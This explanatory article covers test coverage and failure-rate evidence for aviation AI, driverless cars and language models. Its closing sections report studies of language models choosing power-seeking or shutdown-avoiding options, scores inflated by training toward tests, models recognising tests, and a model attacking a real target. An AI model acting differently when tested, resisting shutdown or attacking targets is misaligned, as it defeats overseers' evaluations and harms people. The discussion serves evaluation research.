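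A domain for the runway detector might include distance, height, time of day, visibility and blur from the camera's vibration. Subject experts must check that the list of parameters and their ranges are correct and complete. The developers then check whether the training, validation and test data cover the whole domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into bands and count the examples in every combination of bands.

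The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with five bands each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, so 100,000 images would average 6.4 per combination. If each image were equally likely to fall into any combination, only about 26 combinations would be empty. Real images cluster in ordinary conditions, so many more combinations would be empty. Ten parameters give about 9.8 million combinations, and 100,000 images could cover at most about 1% of them.

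EASA also suggests plotting the data in two or three dimensions and looking for empty spaces. This is easier with many parameters, but a flat plot can hide gaps. An empty space might also represent conditions that never occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C.

Data must be representative as well as complete, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose 1% of landings take place in fog. A representative set of 10,000 images would contain about 100 in fog, or two for each of 50 combinations of other conditions. A developer who wanted more examples of each would have to over-represent fog. EASA's wording doesn't resolve this conflict. The agency asks for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)", but an even spread over the domain usually differs from the distribution in use. A developer could keep two test sets, one to search for failures in rare conditions and one to estimate how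 often the system fails.

Several of EASA's other objectives resemble parts of DO-178C:

- Developers must test the trained model against its requirements and confirm that the tests cover all of them.
- They must check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't upset the model anywhere in the domain.
- They must test it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, with inputs from outside the domain, and with adversarial examples.

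Checking the whole domain is hard for a network with many inputs. Formal proofs could help, but EASA observes that current methods seem to work only for small regions.

EASA also asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform in use than in development. One traditional formula depends on the number of training examples *n* and on the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

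√((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

For *n* = 100,000, *d* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.23, so a model with a 2% error rate in training could have an error rate as high as 25% in use. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 124 million examples, and *d* is usually much larger than 1,000 for a modern network. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large networks and allows developers to calculate one from a large separate test set instead. Both calculations assume that the data come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, so the choice of operating conditions still matters.

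### The rules EASA has proposed since

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA, the specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as not tied to a specific technology. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

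EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Engineers also need an industry standard that sets out how to meet such rules. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been working on one since 2019. The standard will have two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) sets out what a standard would need before machine learning could be used in safety-critical systems.

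Publication of the standard has slipped. The committee's slides gave June 2026 as the target (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but an annual report released that month still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The committee also plans supporting documents, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives mid-2027 as the target for two of them, including one on reinforcement learning.

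Developers therefore have to make many choices themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the operational design domain a key part of the developer's argument that the model is safe.

### Standards that mention neurons

The clearest support for coverage inside a network comes from general guidance on testing. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), known as TR 29119-11, lists six measures: neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. It also has a section on how effective they are. As a technical report, it describes the state of the art and doesn't set requirements, so a developer who ignores neuron coverage doesn't violate it.

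A newer specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), does contain requirements. It calls for developers to identify their system's risks and choose tests that address them. It applies code-based methods to modules "beneath the level of the AI model" and adds separate tests of the data and the trained model. Its section on coverage includes both common measures and specialist ones for AI.

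The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) certifies professional testers. Its *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) defines neuron, multisection and boundary coverage and recommends them mainly for finding parts of a network that the tests haven't exercised. It warns that high coverage doesn't guarantee good performance in the real world, because a network can rely on the wrong pattern and still activate the expected neurons.

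Definitions of boundary coverage vary. ISTQB counts a neuron as covered if its output goes either above or below its training range, while Ma and colleagues count the two ends separately. Tests that push every neuron above its range and none below would score 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. A contract requiring "80% boundary coverage" would therefore need to specify the formula.

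### Rules for cars

Standards for automated vehicles concentrate on data and driving conditions. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Developers who follow it derive requirements for their data from the vehicle's safety requirements, and look for gaps and errors in the data that could make the AI unsafe. The absence of wheelchair users from a set of street photographs would be such a gap.

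The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020. The standard requires developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They must define the operational design domain and explain why their testing covers it well enough. UL 4600 doesn't set one coverage percentage for all vehicles, so developers can choose measures that suit their system, but an assessor has to judge whether the explanation is convincing.

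United Nations Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020, is more prescriptive. It covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver steering. It specifies tests such as following another car and reacting when a vehicle cuts in, and it describes when a careful human driver could avoid a collision. Regulators also audit how the manufacturer designed and tested the system. UN experts have since developed a broader method for automated driving that combines a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring in use.

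The table compares the main documents. Only two of them name neuron coverage, and neither is a safety regulation.

| Document | Main things to cover |
|---|---|
| DO-178C | Requirements and code |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Requirements, data and operational design domain |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Describes neuron coverage and five related measures, but requires none |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Risks, through tests of code, data and models |
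| ISTQB syllabus | Teaches neuron coverage and two related measures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data and safety requirements |
| UL 4600 | Operational design domain, as part of a safety case |
| UN Regulation 157 | Specified driving scenarios |

### Counting combinations of conditions

Testing every combination of conditions is usually impossible, but testing every pair is often cheap. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, have developed measures based on this idea. For *k* parameters with *v* values each, the number of combinations of *t* values is

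C(*k*, *t*) × *vᵗ*

where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* parameters from *k*. Coverage is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test.

Suppose a tester describes driving conditions with 10 parameters, such as weather, light and type of road, and gives each four values. There are 45 pairs of parameters, each with 16 pairs of values, so the tester has 720 pairs of values to cover. Testing every combination of all 10 parameters would take 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, tests.

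| Values combined | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Each test covers 45 pairs, so programs that build such suites usually need only a few dozen tests to cover all 720. A suite of 100 randomly chosen tests would miss only about one pair on average.

A smaller example shows how pair coverage can miss a failure that depends on three conditions. With clear weather or rain, day or night, and city or motorway, there are 12 pairs of conditions. Four tests cover them all: a clear day in the city, a clear night on the motorway, a rainy day on the motorway and a rainy night in the city. A car that fails only on the motorway on a rainy night passes all four tests.

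There is some evidence that failures in ordinary software seldom depend on many conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that a single value triggered 67% of reported failures in a NASA database system, two or fewer values triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. In a web browser, a single value triggered only 29%, but three or fewer triggered 95%.

These results don't necessarily apply to neural networks. A rule in a conventional program often refers to only two or three conditions, so those conditions are enough to trigger a mistake in it. A network that processes images combines thousands of pixel values, and "rain" and "night" describe only a small part of that input. Two photographs can match on all 10 parameters and still produce different outputs.

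### Evidence from learned systems

Direct evidence that combinatorial coverage predicts failures in learned systems is limited, though some results are encouraging. In 2021, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, including two NIST researchers, examined a network that detects aircraft in satellite images. They had about 21,000 images from Southern California and 11,000 from Northern California, and described each by 12 simple features.

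A network trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a network trained on the northern images did about as well on the southern ones. This was surprising because the southern set was almost twice as large. A difference in coverage could explain it. About 12% of the feature pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern set, while only about 2% of those in the southern images were missing from the northern set.

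The result could mean that networks fail on combinations missing from their training data, or that the northern images are harder, since both networks would then do relatively badly on them. Two sets of images aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In 2022, Cody, Lanus and colleagues showed on handwritten digits that coverage of simple image features could help choose difficult test sets, as well as training sets that made networks more robust. This supports using coverage to select data, but experiments on digits can't show whether a vehicle with 95% coverage of its driving conditions will have fewer accidents than one with 85%.

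### The effect of choosing the parameters

A coverage score for operating conditions depends heavily on how the tester describes them. If the tester in the driving example gives each parameter two values instead of four, the number of pairs drops from 720 to 180. Thick fog might then share the value "poor visibility" with light mist, and a data set with no thick fog could reach 100% coverage. Adding an eleventh parameter with four values would raise the total from 720 to 880, so the same tests might have lower coverage even though the car hasn't changed.

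The coverage score does not account for parameters that nobody thought to list. If the list omits the height of the sun, the tests can cover every pair without including a traffic light with the sun directly behind it. This resembles the averaging routine's missing check for zero. Expert review can help, especially if the experts include people who operate the system and people who investigate accidents, but they may also miss parameters.

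Developers also have an incentive to choose a convenient domain. EASA allows them to exclude conditions in which the model doesn't meet its requirements, and to stop refining the domain once the model performs well enough. If a runway detector works badly in snow, its developers could exclude snow and achieve full coverage of the remaining conditions. This can be safe if the aircraft recognises snow and stops relying on the detector. EASA requires developers to specify how the system will monitor its domain. The monitor then needs its own tests in snow, even though the detector's coverage score no longer includes snow.

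## Failure rates in use and failures that tests missed

The main alternative to coverage is to run a system on the kinds of input it will receive in use and count how often it fails. The tester doesn't need to look inside the system, so the method works the same way for a neural network as for ordinary software. However, showing that serious failures are very rare takes an enormous number of tests, and the result holds only if the tests resemble real use.

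### From clean tests to a failure rate

A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it receives in use. Suppose 1% of a railway's passengers are adult students. To follow this profile, a tester would pick passengers at random from the ticket sales, so about one test in a hundred would involve an adult student. If the programmer forgot the words "or student", the fare function overcharges exactly these passengers, and its failure rate is 1%.

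If the failure rate is 1%, each random test passes with probability 0.99, and 300 in a row pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 passes in a row therefore has good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the failure rate is θ, the probability that *n* tests all pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

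(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system meets the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit before the tests.

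The rule holds only if the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The operational profile must also stay the same. If adult students make up 20% of passengers at the start of term, the fare function's failure rate rises from 1% to 20% without any change to the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

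### Why tests can't establish the highest reliability

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure to show that a system meets the requirement.

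NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

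Testing can be quick enough for a system that receives few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't save time this way.

Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

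Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, and the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies in constant use, one such fault would cause about 200 errors a year.

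They also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The observer can be 95% sure only that it will last another 53 hours.

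An observer with good reasons to trust the system would start with more confidence in it. But an observer who finishes a 1,000-hour test believing that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have believed roughly the same before the test began. Most of the confidence in a critical system must therefore come from other evidence, such as reviews, proofs and a simple design.

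A developer's good record provides only a little of this evidence. If ten earlier products all met their requirements and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will too. The remaining 8% chance that it won't is far too high for a system whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

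In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same mathematics to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least this safe, its developers would need

*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

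A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. On average, it would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. Developers can drive further if a death occurs, but the required distance grows quickly.

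| Deaths during the test | Limit on the death rate after *n* miles | Miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years to drive.

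Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to match their rate.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this comes to about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate, a difference too large to be due to chance.

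The human rate is less certain than Waymo's own. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%, which is still large. The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted people, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver.

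The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has checked an earlier part of this record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The injury result is close to Waymo's, but both analyses depend on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

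Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but this doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, whereas Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware. Millions of miles from earlier years would hide a fault introduced by a recent update.

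The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

### Freeway closures

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides across the country.

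Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. Potter reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. It later resumed the service, and its cars entered a closure again.

A low crash rate and a dangerous weakness can exist together because the overall rate is an average. If a share *p*ᵢ of driving takes place in situation *i*, and the car fails there at a rate θᵢ, then

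overall failure rate = Σ *p*ᵢθᵢ

A rare situation adds little to this sum even if the car handles it badly. Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once in 100,000 miles, drives into one closure in ten, and injures somebody in one in a hundred of those cases. Closures would then cause one injury crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

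The average is useful to a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a human driver, but a road worker behind the cones needs to know how often the cars enter closures. The average may also understate the worker's risk, because all the cars run similar software and may make the same mistake. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure.

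| Measure | What it could show about freeway closures |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes per mile on city streets | Nothing, because the closures were on other roads and nobody was hurt |
| Coverage of driving scenarios | Whether any test had included a closure |
| Share of closures that the cars enter | How often the cars fail in this situation |

A list of driving scenarios, like those in some vehicle rules, could have revealed the gap before the first incident if it included closures and nobody had tested one. But by June, Waymo knew about the problem. The scenario would have counted as covered after a single successful test, even if the cars still entered one closure in ten.

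The 3/*n* rule better estimates how many tests the company would need. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, it would have to test about 3,000 closures without a failure. These would need to vary as real closures do, with different signs, barriers, weather and lighting. Repeating one closure 3,000 times on a test track would provide much less evidence.

Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, California's regulator now wants evidence that the system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More miles on city streets would improve the estimate of Waymo's crash rate there but would not provide this evidence.

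### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Developers of language models have a similar problem on a much larger scale. A safety evaluation usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send billions of prompts a day to models in use. If 1,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answers, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the failure rate, which would still allow 3 million dangerous answers per billion prompts.

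Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from each prompt. A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular behaviour. If that probability is one in a hundred for one prompt and one in a billion for another, a tester who runs each prompt once will probably see two refusals and miss the difference.

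Jones and colleagues calculated most of these probabilities directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which is much faster than generating millions of answers. They then studied how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by about the same factor.

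For example, suppose the top 1% of test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ *Q* falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3. A tester can extend this pattern to larger numbers of prompts.

| Number of prompts, *n* | −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) | Elicitation probability, *Q*(*n*) | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
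| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

No prompt in this test would be likely to produce a dangerous answer on a single attempt. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts would probably do so about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, rather than to two points.

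To check the method, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all models and test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, so they may have mattered little in practice. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a bell curve.

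Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose harmful actions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, when developers gave it different instructions about its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the model only had to choose between two written options, and its choice may not match what it would do during a real task.

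In the largest experiments, the forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would mean forecasting for a million times as many, and nobody can easily check that forecast before release. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use, but attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail. The forecasts also cover only the behaviours that developers choose to measure, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so they don't reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for.

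### Training towards the test

A test can also stop representing real use when developers train the model to do well on it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared several kinds of training meant to improve a model's behaviour. Training directly on cases similar to a test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task that looked quite different from the test, reduced bad behaviour on the test to about zero.

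How well a good test score predicts the failure rate in use therefore depends on how the developers achieved it. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 4% of questions, both on a test and in use, and 5% of the questions in use resemble those on the test. If training removes every bad answer to questions of this kind and changes nothing else, the failure rate falls to 0% on the test but only to 3.8% in use.

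Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem. The model could pass 100,000 of them, and the 3/*n* rule would correctly put its failure rate on such questions below 0.003%, but its failure rate on the other 95% of questions would still be 4%. To detect this, the developers need a second test that they haven't used to choose or adjust the training.

### When a model recognises a test

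Testing language models is also difficult because a model can sometimes identify a test from its wording or setting. Somebody can write an ordinary program to behave differently during tests, but a language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a security test in which a model had attacked a real target. The institute replayed the scenario with several models. Newer models attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested.

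The newer models may behave better in general. Or they may behave better only when they recognise a test, in which case the lower attack rate would exaggerate the improvement in real use. If a model recognised 80% of tests and never attacked in those, but attacked in 20% of the others, testers would see an attack rate of 4%. In real use, where nothing suggests a test, the rate could be 20%.

In the replays, telling the original model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the model attacked only because it lacked this information. But the model might not have treated the statement as true, since a tester could write the same words in an invented scenario.

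Testers can compare the attack rate in runs where a model mentions a test with the rate in runs where it doesn't. This is only a partial check because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that look most artificial may also differ in other ways. It is better to make tests hard to distinguish from use. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluations from earlier users' prompts, running small trials with real users and continuing to measure risk after release. Using real prompts would bring the tests closer to the operational profile and remove some signs of an artificial test.

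### Comparing evaluations with later incidents

Researchers compared the test coverage of ordinary programs with the bugs that people reported after release. A similar study of AI systems would compare how broadly each system was evaluated before release with its number of serious incidents per use. It would need a common list of risks, because otherwise a developer could make an evaluation look broader by dividing one risk into ten small tests.

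It would also need to know how much people used each system. IIHS found that this information is missing even for driverless cars. American regulators require companies to report crashes, but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates or check whether broader testing goes with fewer crashes per mile.

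Even with complete records, simply comparing models' incident counts with the breadth of their evaluations could mislead. Developers may evaluate the most capable models most broadly because they expect them to be the most dangerous, and those models may also have the most users. More broadly evaluated models would then have more incidents even if the evaluations prevented many others, just as the well-tested payment module had more bug reports than the module that changed the screen colours.

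The number of systems would also limit the study. With 20 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant. Detecting a correlation of −0.3 with reasonable reliability would take about 85 models. Researchers could get more data by comparing different risks within each model, such as by checking whether incidents are more common in areas that the developers didn't test. This would resemble the comparisons of covered and uncovered code, which showed clearer differences than the comparisons of whole programs.
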